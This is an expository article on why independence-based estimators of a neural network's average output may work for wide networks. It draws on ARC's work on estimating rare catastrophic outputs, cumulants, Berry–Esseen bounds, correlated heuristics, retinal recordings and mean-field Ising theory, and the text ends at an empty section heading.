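# Why independence-based estimators may suit wide networks of many weak heuristics

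## Estimating what a network does on average without running it

A neural network with fixed weights maps each input to one output. If the inputs are drawn at random from a known distribution, the outputs have an average. The usual way to find that average is to run the network on many random inputs and take the mean of the results. A smaller line of research tries to calculate it from the weights without running the network. An exact calculation is usually infeasible because the parts of a network depend on one another in too many ways to track. Researchers therefore use independence-based estimators, which ignore some or all of these dependences and treat the parts as independent unless the researchers have noticed a reason not to.

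Ignoring dependences between a network's components may hardly affect the estimate when the output is a sum of many small, weakly related contributions, because such sums behave predictably. It should do more harm when a few large components determine the output, since missing even one dependence between them can make the estimate badly wrong.

Much of the research comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on the theory of AI safety. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC explains that it wants to estimate the probability that a model produces a catastrophic output when such outputs are so rare that random tests would almost never find one. A developer with a good estimate could train the model to lower that probability.

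### The network and the quantity wanted

The simplest network to study is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the sum z. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same inputs. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth L is the number of hidden layers, which are the layers between the input and the output.

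Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, write such a network as

M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ(W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ(W⁽¹⁾x) … ),

where each W is an n × n table of weights and φ is the activation function. The input X consists of n independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The quantity wanted is E[M(X)], one average for each output neuron. They draw the weights themselves from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The 2 is there because ReLU removes half the mean square of a symmetric signal, so that without it the activations would shrink from layer to layer.

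Many quantities can be written as a network's average output, including the probability of a rare event. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues replace the last activation function with a threshold that gives 1 when the sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the sum exceeds 3, which rarely happens.

The first layer's averages are easy to compute exactly. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and a variance σ² equal to the sum of the squared weights, and the average of its ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The second layer is harder because the first hidden layer's neurons are correlated, since they share the same inputs, and are not Gaussian, since each is exactly zero half the time. Computing the second layer's averages exactly would require knowing how all n neurons vary together.

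### The sampling baseline

Sampling, also called Monte Carlo, avoids the difficulty by running the network on N random inputs and averaging the outputs. Its expected squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N. Wu and colleagues divide all their errors by that variance, so sampling's expected error on their scale is exactly 1/N.

The typical error therefore falls only as 1/√N, so one more decimal digit of accuracy requires a hundred times as many runs. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup*, the guide to a public contest on this estimation problem, gives the example of a network of width 256 with 8 layers, for which 1% accuracy takes roughly 10,000 runs at about a million arithmetic operations each.

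Sampling is still a hard baseline to beat. It requires no understanding of the network, it works however complicated the weights are, and its error does not grow with depth. But it estimates the probability of rare events poorly. If an event has probability p, the squared error of sampling with N samples is about p/N, while the squared error of guessing zero is p². Guessing zero is therefore more accurate when p is below 1/N.

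### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a habit of mathematicians. Someone who knows the averages of X and Y, but nothing about how they are related, can guess that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. For two events, the equivalent guess is P(A and B) ≈ P(A)P(B). They keep this guess unless someone finds a reason to expect a correlation.

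Their example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number between 1 and N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. For numbers just above 10,000 that is about one in nine, so the estimated chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is about one in a hundred. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections lower the estimate, and together all the known corrections raise it by about 30%.

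The default has worked well so far, but it fails for x and x + 1. It again gives a chance of about one in a hundred that both are prime, though one of the two is always even, so they are never both prime beyond 2 and 3. The first estimate gives no sign of this problem. Christiano and colleagues note that such an estimate can express the ordinary uncertainty of chance, but not the possibility that an unnoticed link overturns the estimate altogether.

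They also show that assuming independence by default can fail in a small computation. Their example is a circuit with three binary inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates is on. Treating every gate as independent gives each of these two gates a 3/8 chance of being on, so the estimated chance that the circuit outputs 1 is 30/64. The true chance is 2/8. The estimate is too high because it ignores that the two gates share an input and therefore tend to agree.

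Mistakes of this sort can be far larger for rare events. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center imagines a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Multiplying these gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Confirming that figure by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes only about 3 million. But multiplying the separate estimates is valid only if the conditions are independent. If they had a common cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, and the product would be too small by a factor of a trillion. The example assumes that someone understands the model well enough to know the conditions are independent, rather than just presuming it.

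### Means, covariances and third cumulants

Researchers use cumulants, a sequence of numbers that describe a distribution, to specify which dependences an estimator keeps. Three of them matter here.

- The first cumulant is the mean, κ(X) = E[X].
- The second is the covariance, κ(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. It is positive when X and Y tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high as the other is low. The covariance of X with itself is its variance.
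- The third is κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − κ(X, Y)E[Z] − κ(X, Z)E[Y] − κ(Y, Z)E[X]. It measures what three variables do jointly beyond what their means and pairwise covariances account for. For a single variable taken three times, it measures lopsidedness.

The third cumulant can capture dependence that covariances miss. Let X and Y be independent fair coins worth +1 or −1, and let Z be their product. Every pair among the three is independent, so all their covariances are zero, but any two of the values determine the third. The third cumulant of X, Y and Z is 1. For Gaussian variables, all cumulants from the third upwards are zero, so means and covariances describe the distribution completely.

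The presumption of independence means setting an unknown covariance to zero. Christiano and colleagues also set any unknown higher cumulant to zero until someone notices an interaction of that order. Dropping the third and higher cumulants is equivalent to treating the variables as jointly Gaussian. They argue that a Gaussian is the least committal distribution with the given covariances, because it has the greatest entropy, and that if the true distribution is different, we have no idea in which direction it differs.

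An estimator that keeps only means stores one number per neuron. The strictest version is very crude, estimating the average of the square of a standard Gaussian as 0 when the right answer is 1. Estimating the mean of a ReLU neuron also requires a variance, because the average of max(z, 0) depends on how widely z varies. The version that Wu and colleagues use therefore adds a single number per layer, the average variance of its neurons. It estimates the variance of the next neuron's sum as that number times the sum of the squared weights. This is the formula for independent terms, so it ignores any dependence between different neurons.

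An estimator that keeps means and covariances also stores a number for every pair of neurons, so at width 256 it holds 32,896 variances and covariances in addition to the 256 means. It includes the cross terms when computing the variance of a sum, so it can account for two neurons tending to fire together. It still ignores three-way effects such as the one among the coins. It takes about as much computation as running n samples, so the extra accuracy has to justify the extra work. Cumulant propagation generalizes this method by carrying such numbers through the network layer by layer, up to a chosen order K.

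Keeping some covariances and setting the rest to zero can produce impossible estimates. Christiano and colleagues take three variables with mean 0 and variance 1, where X and Y have covariance 0.9, Y and Z have covariance 0.9, and the covariance of X and Z is unknown. Setting the unknown covariance to zero gives (X − 2Y + Z)² an average of −1.2, but a square can't be negative. They consider defaulting to zero better than nothing, but don't think it is the right default.

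### Two kinds of average

A wide network with random weights has two sources of randomness, and it is easy to mix up the averages that go with them.

What physicists call a quenched average holds the weights fixed and varies the inputs, so it describes one particular network. An annealed average holds the input fixed and varies the weights, so it describes a whole population of untrained networks. Wu and colleagues point out that almost all of the large literature on wide random networks, including the well-known result that infinitely wide ones behave as Gaussian processes, is about the annealed case. The estimators discussed here are for the quenched case.

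The two averages can be quite different. For an MLP with one hidden layer and weights drawn as above, the average output over random weights is 0 for every input, because the final weights are as likely to be negative as positive. A particular network's average over inputs depends on its own weights, and for large n it typically lies about 0.8 above or below zero, against a typical output size of about 1.4. An estimator that returned 0 for every network would get the annealed average exactly right but would be useless for estimating a particular network's average.

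Wu and colleagues use random weights to grade an estimator. The estimator receives the weights of one network and produces an estimate, which they compare with the true value for that network. They then average the squared errors over many random draws of the weights. A low average error therefore means that the estimator performs well on typical random networks, though it could still fail on a particular unusual one.

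### The argument in four steps

The case for independence-based estimators in wide networks runs as follows.

1. Each neuron takes a sum of many small terms. With independent random weights of variance 2/n, a typical term supplies about 1/n of the variance of the sum, which at width 256 is less than half a percent.
2. The terms depend on one another only weakly. Wu and colleagues put the typical covariance between two different neurons at order 1/√n, while a neuron's own variance stays the same size as n grows.
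3. A sum of many small, weakly dependent terms is close to Gaussian. Its mean and variance then nearly describe it, and higher cumulants enter as small corrections.
4. The next layer preserves the situation. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, and the next table of weights mixes the results afresh, so the neurons that follow again take sums of many small, weakly dependent terms.

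The second step is less secure than it looks. A covariance of order 1/√n is small, but a layer has about n²/2 pairs of neurons, and whether their covariances matter together depends on whether they cancel in the sum. The fourth step is safest when the depth stays fixed and the width grows. AIcrowd tells contestants that neurons are nearly independent at shallow depth, but that correlations build up layer by layer until the independence assumption fails.

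ARC has not published the argument in quite this form, but it endorses each step for wide MLPs of fixed depth with independent random weights and Gaussian inputs. The first step follows from how the weights are drawn. Wu and colleagues state the second and use the third as a working approximation. Their error analysis supplies the fourth by showing that the error left after several layers still shrinks as the width grows. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the evidence for ReLU is experimental.

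The Alignment Research Center (ARC) claims much less for trained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) warns that training can make particular higher-order deviations from a Gaussian much more important, and suggests that an estimator would need added information about which ones to track. *Competing with sampling* gives a similar warning for a network with a single wide hidden layer. If the final weights are the worst possible ones, the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones, so dropping the higher-order ones may give a poor estimate.

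Extending the argument to trained networks requires assuming that they compute with many weak heuristics. A heuristic here is a small component, perhaps a few neurons, that pushes the output towards an answer when some simple pattern is present. If a trained network reached its answers by adding up thousands of these pushes, each small and most unrelated, the first two steps would hold roughly as they do for a random network, and the other two might follow. This is an inference, not a claim ARC makes. Its weak point is the second step, because training does not ensure that heuristics are unrelated. Two heuristics that respond to the same cause will be active on the same inputs and may well push the output the same way.

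## Sums of many small terms, with and without correlation

The first three steps of the argument are about sums of random terms, so probability theory can test them without any network. Take n terms X₁, …, Xₙ, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

S = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ)/√n.

If the terms are independent, dividing by √n keeps the variance of S at 1 however many terms there are. Weights of variance 2/n similarly keep the variance in a random network from growing with n.

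### Independent terms

Two rules give the shape of S. The cumulants of independent variables add, so the k-th cumulant of X + Y is the k-th cumulant of X plus that of Y. And multiplying a variable by c multiplies its k-th cumulant by cᵏ. If each term has k-th cumulant κₖ, the k-th cumulant of S is therefore

n × n^(−k/2) × κₖ = n^(1−k/2) κₖ.

Plain averages of powers don't follow the first rule. For independent X and Y with mean 0, E[(X + Y)⁴] contains the cross term 6E[X²]E[Y²]. The fourth cumulant of a variable Z with mean 0 is E[Z⁴] − 3E[Z²]², and when Z = X + Y, the subtraction removes that cross term.

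For k = 2 the formula gives 1, whatever n is. The third cumulant, called the skewness when the variance is 1, shrinks as 1/√n, and the fourth shrinks as 1/n. At n = 10,000, the skewness of S is 1/100 of a single term's, and the fourth cumulant is 1/10,000 of a single term's. As n grows, all cumulants except the mean and variance go to zero, so S approaches a Gaussian, as the central limit theorem states.

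How large n must be depends on how skewed the terms are. Suppose each term is a heuristic that is active on only 1% of inputs, which gives it a skewness of about 9.8. A sum of 10,000 such terms has a skewness of about 0.1, but a sum of 100 has a skewness of about 1. With 100 terms, an average of one is active per input, and often none is, so the sum can't follow a bell curve. For rarely active heuristics, the number active at once therefore predicts better than the total number whether the sum will be close to a bell curve.

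### How close the sum is to a Gaussian

The Berry–Esseen theorem, which Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen proved separately in the early 1940s, puts a limit on the error. If the terms are independent and share one distribution, then for every x

|P(S ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ Cβ/√n,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is at most x, and β is the average of |X|³, which is never less than 1. C is a fixed number. Esseen showed that it can't be below 0.4097. Shevtsova (2011), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen type inequalities*, proved that 0.4748 is large enough, and has since lowered this to 0.469. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, prove that 0.4097 itself works for large enough n, though their proof needs n to be at least 2exp(10¹⁷). For practical purposes the constant is 0.469.

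For 10,000 fair coins worth +1 or −1, β is 1 and the bound is 0.0047. The actual error reaches 0.0040, because the sum takes only discrete values and equals zero with probability 0.008. The theorem's bound therefore could not be much tighter.

But the theorem limits the absolute error, and for rare events the relative error matters more. A standard Gaussian exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. With an error of up to 0.0047, the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.006. Guaranteeing a relative error below 10% with the theorem takes about 12 million terms at this threshold, and about 3 × 10¹⁴ at a threshold of 5, where the Gaussian probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The theorem is therefore little help with the very rare outputs that concern the Alignment Research Center.

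The actual error in the tail is usually much smaller than the guarantee. He and Cheng use a standard expansion in their proof that gives its leading part. If γ is the skewness of S and φ is the Gaussian density, then

P(S > x) ≈ 1 − Φ(x) + (γ/6)(x² − 1)φ(x).

The expansion applies to terms whose values don't lie on an evenly spaced grid. For terms whose values do, He and Cheng first add a little noise to smooth out the steps. With γ = 0.1, the correction lowers the probability of exceeding 0 by 1.3% and raises the probability of exceeding 3 by 44%. At 5, the correction is twice the Gaussian estimate, so neither the Gaussian estimate nor the expansion is reliable there.

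Integrating the formula gives the effect of skewness on the average output of a ReLU neuron, max(S − a, 0), which is active when S exceeds a. The correction is γaφ(a)/6. It is zero at a = 0, so skewness causes no first-order error for a neuron that is active half the time. With γ = 0.1, the correction is 5% of the average at a = 1 and 58% at a = 3. A Gaussian approximation therefore has the smallest relative error for neurons that are often active and the largest for those that are rarely active.

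### When a few terms dominate

Equal terms are the best case. More generally, let S = a₁X₁ + … + aₙXₙ, where the squared coefficients sum to 1, so that aᵢ² is term i's share of the variance. If the terms are independent and all have skewness γ, the skewness of S is γ times the sum of the aᵢ³.

Suppose one term holds half the variance and the others split the rest equally. The large term contributes 0.354γ to the skewness regardless of n, while the combined contribution of the others falls as 1/√n. The skewness of the sum therefore approaches 0.354γ as n grows.

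If the large term is a heuristic that is active on 1% of inputs, it adds about 7 to S when active, and S then almost certainly exceeds 3. The true probability of exceeding 3 is about 0.010, while the Gaussian estimate is 0.00135. If the large term is a fair coin instead, the true probability is about 0.0003, and the Gaussian estimate is more than four times the true value, even though the variance is exactly right in both cases.

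An effective number of terms makes this easier to compare across networks. Write vᵢ for the share of variance aᵢ², and define

n_eff = 1/(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²).

When all n terms have equal shares, n_eff equals n. In the example with one large term, n_eff approaches 4 as the number of small terms grows. If all the terms have the same fourth cumulant, the fourth cumulant of S is exactly that value divided by n_eff. The skewness of S is at most the skewness of a single term divided by √n_eff.

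Random Gaussian weights vary in size, which lowers n_eff to about n/3, or 85 at width 256, but n_eff still grows in proportion to the width. Other patterns are less favourable. If the kth-largest share of the variance is 1/k of the largest, 1,000 terms have an n_eff of only 34, and a million terms have 126. No single term looks dominant, since the largest of the thousand holds just 13% of the variance, yet extra width raises n_eff very little. A trained network could have either pattern, and the only way to tell is to measure it.

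### Small correlations that add up

So far the terms have been independent. Now let every pair have the same correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances, each equal to 1, and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρ. Dividing by n gives

Var(S) = [n + n(n − 1)ρ]/n = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, the variance of S is 10.99, while an estimator that assumes independence gives 1. If S is close to Gaussian, it exceeds 3 with probability 0.18. The estimator that assumes independence gives 0.00135, which is too small by a factor of about 135.

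Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.01 between two terms takes tens of thousands of observations, so anyone who examined the terms in pairs would probably call them independent. But a hundred runs would be enough to show that the variance of S is about 11 rather than 1.

The average of S is 0 with or without the correlation, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Ignoring the correlation causes an error in the average only after a nonlinear function, such as a threshold or activation function, is applied to the sum. The average of a ReLU grows with the standard deviation of S, and here the correlation raises it from 0.40 to 1.32. The estimate passed to the next layer then has the wrong average as well as the wrong variance.

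Adding width makes this problem worse. With ρ fixed at 0.01, the variance is 11 at n = 1,000 and 101 at n = 10,000. A correlation shared by all pairs is harmless only if it is much smaller than 1/n. Averaging many such terms does not remove the noise either. An average of 1,000 terms with ρ = 0.01 is as noisy as an average of 91 independent terms, and adding more terms can never make it less noisy than an average of 100 independent terms.

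### Signs matter as much as sizes

Keep n = 1,000 and correlations of size 0.01, but make each one positive or negative at random. The formula becomes

Var(S) = 1 + (2/n) × (sum of the correlations over all pairs).

There are about n²/2 pairs. When the signs are random, the correlations mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.01 × n/√2. The variance therefore changes by only about 0.014, compared with 10 when the signs are equal.

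More generally, random-sign correlations of size c/√n change the variance by about 1.4c/√n, which shrinks as the network gets wider. Correlations of the same size with equal signs add about c√n, which grows. (For random signs, c must be below about 1/2, because otherwise some combination of the terms would have a negative variance, which is impossible.) Wu and colleagues' estimate that covariances between neurons in a random network are of order 1/√n therefore supports assuming independence only if the signs are mixed.

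The weights count too. If every pair of terms has correlation ρ and term i has weight wᵢ, the variance of the weighted sum is

(1 − ρ) × (sum of the wᵢ²) + ρ × (sum of the wᵢ)².

In the example with variance 10.99, every weight is 1/√1,000. Reversing the sign of half the weights makes the second part zero and reduces the variance to 0.99. The correlations between the terms haven't changed, but they now cancel in the sum. The effect of correlation therefore depends on the weights as well as the terms. A positive correlation between two heuristics raises the variance if they push the output in the same direction and lowers it if they push in opposite directions.

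In a random network, the outgoing weights are independent of the correlations among the neurons that feed them, so the covariance terms in the output's variance have mixed signs. Training can improve accuracy by making heuristics that tend to be right together push the output in the same direction, so the signs may not stay mixed.

### Heuristics that share a cause

Useful heuristics tend to be correlated because they all track the right answer. Suppose the right answer Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of 100 heuristics contributes Y with probability 0.6 and −Y with probability 0.4. Suppose also that their errors are independent given Y. Each heuristic is then equally likely to contribute +1 or −1, but any two agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so their correlation is 0.04. By the variance formula, the variance of the total is 4.96 times the independence estimate.

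Conditioning on the answer, Y, corrects the estimate. The number of positive contributions follows a binomial distribution with mean 60 when Y = +1 and mean 40 when Y = −1. The contributions are independent within each case, so one can calculate the two cases separately and average the results. The table compares this method with two simpler ones, which are assuming independence throughout and using a single Gaussian with the correct mean and variance.

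| Positive contributions, out of 100 | Assuming independence | Gaussian with correct variance | Conditioning on the answer (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| 65 or more | 0.0018 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| 75 or more | 0.0000003 | 0.014 | 0.0006 |

Correcting the variance makes the estimate much better at 65, but at 75 it is still more than 20 times too high. The true distribution has two humps, which no single Gaussian can match. Leen and Shea-Brown (2012), in *A simple mechanism for higher-order correlations in integrate-and-fire neurons*, found a similar mismatch in simulated neurons that accumulate input and fire when the total passes a threshold. Each neuron received its own noise plus a shared input. For 100 neurons, a model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a distribution of joint firing very different from the simulated one.

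The correlation in the example can't be removed without making the heuristics useless. If each heuristic is right with probability 1/2 + ε, the correlation between two of them is 4ε², and the extra variance is about 4ε²n. This is the square of S's average, which is 2ε√n when the answer is +1 and −2ε√n when it is −1. If the extra variance were small enough to ignore, the distributions of S for the two answers would overlap almost completely, and S would barely indicate the answer. In the example, the majority is right about 97% of the time, and the variance is five times the independence estimate.

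A trained network that gets reliable answers by adding up many weak heuristics of this kind can't also have negligible correlations between them. At best, the heuristics are independent after conditioning on what they share, such as the correct answer. An estimator then has to identify what they share from the weights alone, without labels. If there are several shared causes, the number of cases multiplies, so twenty yes-or-no causes give about a million. The heuristics may also share more than the answer. Two that respond to the same misleading word will tend to be wrong on the same inputs, so they remain correlated even after the answer is fixed.

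### Uncorrelated pairs are not enough

A sum of many small terms can be far from Gaussian even if every correlation is zero. A larger version of the earlier three-coin example shows how far.

Ten tossed fair coins each have the value +1 or −1. Every non-empty group of these coins has a product, which is +1 if the group contains an even number of −1s and −1 if it contains an odd number. There are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 such products. Each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and any two are independent. Their sum divided by √1,023 has a variance of exactly 1, as the independence estimate predicts, and each term contributes about 0.1% of that variance.

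The sum takes only two values, however. If all ten coins are +1, every product is +1 and S is about 32. In every other case the products add up to −1, so S is about −0.03. The average of its ReLU is 0.031, but the Gaussian estimate is 0.40. The probability that S exceeds 5 is 1/1,024, more than 3,000 times the Gaussian figure. (At a threshold of 3 the Gaussian happens to be nearly right, so checking one threshold can mislead.)

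The terms satisfy two of the conditions in the four-step argument, since they are individually small and have no pairwise correlation, but they are not independent in larger groups. An estimator that tracked third cumulants would detect the dependence, because the skewness of S is about 32 instead of nearly zero. However, it would have to track the right cumulants among those of roughly 180 million possible triples, or find a shortcut. One can also build versions in which all triples are independent and the dependence appears only in larger groups.

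Parity is an extreme case, and many simple functions are easier to approximate. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* compares logical functions by how much of the output can be predicted from each input's separate effect. These effects capture AND and OR almost exactly, but they capture nothing about the parity of two fair coins, because knowing one coin still leaves the result at even odds. Whether a trained network is more like AND and OR or more like parity is an empirical question.

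### Weak correlations in the retina

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they began to record many cells at once. Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, from a salamander retina shown natural movies (*Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, 2006). They noted whether each cell fired in each 20-millisecond window. Correlations between cells were weak, with 90% between −0.02 and 0.1.

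Assuming independence was accurate to within a few percent for a typical pair of cells, but it failed badly for all 40 cells together. Seven cells fired together about 1,000 times as often as independence predicted, and ten fired together about 100,000 times as often. Ten cells fired together several times a minute, when the prediction was once every three weeks. Predictions for individual patterns were also far off. In one group of ten cells, a pattern with five cells firing appeared once a minute, when the prediction was once in three years.

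Accounts differ on the size of the error. *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (Tkačik, Marre and colleagues, 2013) analysed a later recording and found that ten of 40 cells fired together about 10,000 times as often as independence predicted. A review, *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), gives a factor of about 1,000 for ten of 40 cells. Most of the error is in the tail of the distribution, and the variance is affected much less. The median correlation in the later recording was 0.017. If 40 cells had equal firing rates and every pair had that correlation, the variance of the number firing would be only about 1.7 times the independence estimate.

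Schneidman and colleagues then tested two corrections on 250 groups of ten cells. The first was a pairwise model, the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those with the measured firing rates and pairwise correlations. For continuous variables, this distribution would be a Gaussian. The model needed only 55 parameters per group and accounted for about 90% of the departure from independence, measured as a loss of entropy.

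The second repair conditioned on a shared cause, the movie. It used each cell's firing rate at every moment, measured over repeated showings, and treated the cells as independent given the moment. This model took about 10,000 parameters and still did worse than the pairwise model in 232 of the 250 groups. It did worst where the cells were most strongly correlated. So conditioning on an obvious shared cause doesn't always restore independence, even when the experimenter can control and repeat that cause.

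The success of the pairwise model in groups of ten cells raised hopes that pairs would suffice for whole populations. Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, argued that the small-group result was no evidence for this. When the average number of cells that fire in one time window is well below 1, three cells seldom fire together, so a pairwise model fits well almost regardless of the true distribution. In this range, its error relative to the independent model's grows in proportion to N − 2, where N is the number of cells. Only measurements beyond this range can show whether the error levels off. Roudi and colleagues put the average for the 2006 experiment at about 0.35, too low to justify extrapolating to large populations.

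*On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) reports that pairwise models also approximated randomly generated, strongly coupled networks surprisingly well, so a good fit may reveal little about the particular system under study.

Larger recordings partly confirmed the worry. Tkačik and colleagues fitted models to as many as 120 cells from a patch of retina that contained about 200. The pairwise model was accurate for ten cells, but at 40 it missed the tail of the distribution of joint firing. At 100 it misestimated the probability that every cell was silent by a factor of nearly three, though the error from assuming independence was many orders of magnitude larger.

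Tkačik and colleagues improved the pairwise model by also matching the distribution of the number of cells firing at once. For 100 cells, this adds about 100 parameters to the existing 5,050, whereas including every triple would add more than 160,000. The change roughly halved the error in predicted three-cell correlations, even though the distribution doesn't specify which cells fire. They note that the extra term is equivalent to a single hidden variable that interacts with every cell, perhaps a neuron that inhibits the whole population, but they caution against taking the comparison literally.

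## Mean-field approximations for units that influence one another

The pairwise model that Schneidman and colleagues fitted to retinal cells is the Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets. It has n units, each with the value +1 or −1, and a coupling for each pair. A positive coupling makes the two units more likely to agree, and a negative one makes them more likely to disagree. Most of the examples so far took the correlations as given. In an Ising model the couplings produce them, so computing the model's averages is much like computing a network's average output from its weights.

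### The naive mean-field approximation

Jain, Koehler and Mossel (2018), in *The Mean-Field Approximation*, write the model as

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ),

where J is a symmetric table of numbers with zeros on its diagonal. The sum counts each pair twice, so the coupling between units i and j is 2Jᵢⱼ. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it directly means summing over all 2ⁿ combinations of values, which is hopeless beyond a few dozen units. Its logarithm F, the free energy, is worth the trouble because the averages and correlations follow from how F changes when the couplings change.

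An old formula turns the sum into a search over probability distributions μ:

F = max over μ of [Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ E_μ[XᵢXⱼ] + H(μ)].

The first part is larger when the units take values that the couplings favour, and the second, the entropy H, is larger when the distribution is more spread out. The true distribution P gives the maximum, F. Any other μ falls short of F by exactly its Kullback–Leibler divergence from P, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

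The naive mean-field approximation searches only the distributions in which all units are independent. E[XᵢXⱼ] is then mᵢmⱼ, where mᵢ is the mean of unit i, so n numbers describe each candidate. The best candidate gives a value F* that is never above F, and its means satisfy

mᵢ = tanh(Σⱼ 2Jᵢⱼmⱼ).

Each unit therefore responds to the others' averages as if those averages were constants. This extends the presumption of independence as Christiano and colleagues use it, because the means are also unknown and assuming independence helps to find them. The usual method is to guess the means, compute the right-hand side, use the results as the new guesses, and repeat. Jain and colleagues prove that the guesses converge exponentially fast if, for every unit, the absolute values of its couplings add up to less than 1 by some fixed margin.

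Now suppose that every unit has d neighbours and a coupling of β/d with each, so that β is the total influence on a unit. All the means are then equal, and the equation becomes

m = tanh(βm).

When β is at most 1, the only solution is m = 0. Above 1 there are also a positive and a negative solution, which are about ±0.86 at β = 1.5. Mean-field theory therefore predicts a sudden change at β = 1, above which the units tend to favour the same state. Whether this prediction is true depends on the number of neighbours, even though that number no longer appears in the equation.

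### Many weak couplings and a few strong ones

Jain and colleagues prove that for every Ising model

F − F* ≤ 200 n^(2/3) ‖J‖^(2/3) [log(n‖J‖ + e)]^(1/3),

where ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of all the Jᵢⱼ², and e is about 2.718. Dividing by n gives the error per unit, which is at most 200(‖J‖²/n)^(1/3) times the logarithmic factor. The quantity ‖J‖²/n is the sum of a unit's squared Jᵢⱼ, averaged over units. With d equal neighbours it is β²/(4d). Spreading the same total influence over eight times as many neighbours therefore halves the bound, apart from the logarithm, which changes slowly.

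The same quantity appears in an earlier theorem. Basak and Mukherjee (2015), in *Universality of the mean-field for the Potts model*, allow each unit to take any fixed number of values and write the couplings as a table Aₙ, which for the Ising model is 2J. They assume that

- tr(Aₙ²) = o(n), meaning that the sum of all the squared couplings grows more slowly than n;
- the largest possible value of Σᵢ|Σⱼ Aₙ(i, j)xⱼ|, with every xⱼ between 0 and 1, grows no faster than n.

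The second condition limits the total influence on a typical unit. If both conditions hold, the error per unit goes to zero as n grows. For positive couplings on a graph, scaled so that the total influence on a typical unit stays fixed, this error goes to zero if the average number of neighbours grows without limit, however slowly.

This is the rigorous version of the idea that many weak influences are easier to handle than a few strong ones. The mean-field approximation can fail when the influences are few and strong. If the units form a chain closed into a ring, each has only two neighbours and a coupling of β/2 with each. The mean-field equation is still m = tanh(βm), which wrongly predicts a transition at β = 1. Ernst Ising solved the chain exactly in the 1920s and found no transition. The mean is zero at every β, and two units r places apart have correlation [tanh(β/2)]ʳ. At β = 1.5,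 neighbours disagree about 18% of the time, so little of the correlation remains after a few steps along the chain.

The table compares this chain with a fully connected model, in which every pair of units has a coupling of 1.5/n. The values are for large n.

| At β = 1.5 | Fully connected | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field free energy per unit | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| True free energy per unit | 0.808 | 0.951 |
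| Correlation between neighbours | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Correlation between units ten places apart | 0.74 (all units are neighbours) | 0.01 |

The theorems show that the error shrinks, but they don't give a usable estimate of its size. For the fully connected model with 1,000 units, Jain and colleagues' bound is about 31,000, while the actual error in F is about 0.75.

### Strong correlations from weak couplings

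The fully connected model also shows that an approximation can give an accurate free energy while missing strong correlations between units. With 1,000 units at β = 1.5, each coupling is 0.0015. Two units with that coupling and no others would have a correlation of 0.0015, but in the full model their correlation is about 0.74, roughly 500 times as large.

The units are correlated because they almost always lean in the same direction. Given that direction, each unit has a mean of about +0.86 or −0.86. Reversing every unit leaves the probability of a configuration unchanged, so each unit's overall mean is 0. The product of two units averages 0.86², or about 0.74, in either direction, and this equals their covariance because their overall means are 0. The variance of the sum of all 1,000 units is therefore about 740 times what independence predicts.

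The mean-field solution covers only one of the two signs, so it has the wrong mean and covariance for the model as a whole, even though its free energy is off by only 0.75 in about 808. Leaving out the other sign accounts for log 2, or 0.69, of that error. Low error in the sense of these theorems therefore does not guarantee that pairs of units are nearly uncorrelated.

Fixing the overall sign restores independence, much as conditioning on the answer did for the heuristics that shared a cause, but not completely. Given a positive sign, each pair of units still has a covariance of about 0.17/n. These covariances are tiny but all positive, so together they make the variance of the sum about 65% higher than the independence estimate. They would hardly affect an estimate of a single unit's mean.

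In this model, one yes-or-no fact accounts for nearly all the dependence. But Jain and colleagues show that for some Ising models, even a mixture of a fixed number of independent distributions has an error as large as their bound allows, apart from the logarithm. An estimator for those models therefore can't rely on a small set of cases.

### Couplings with random signs

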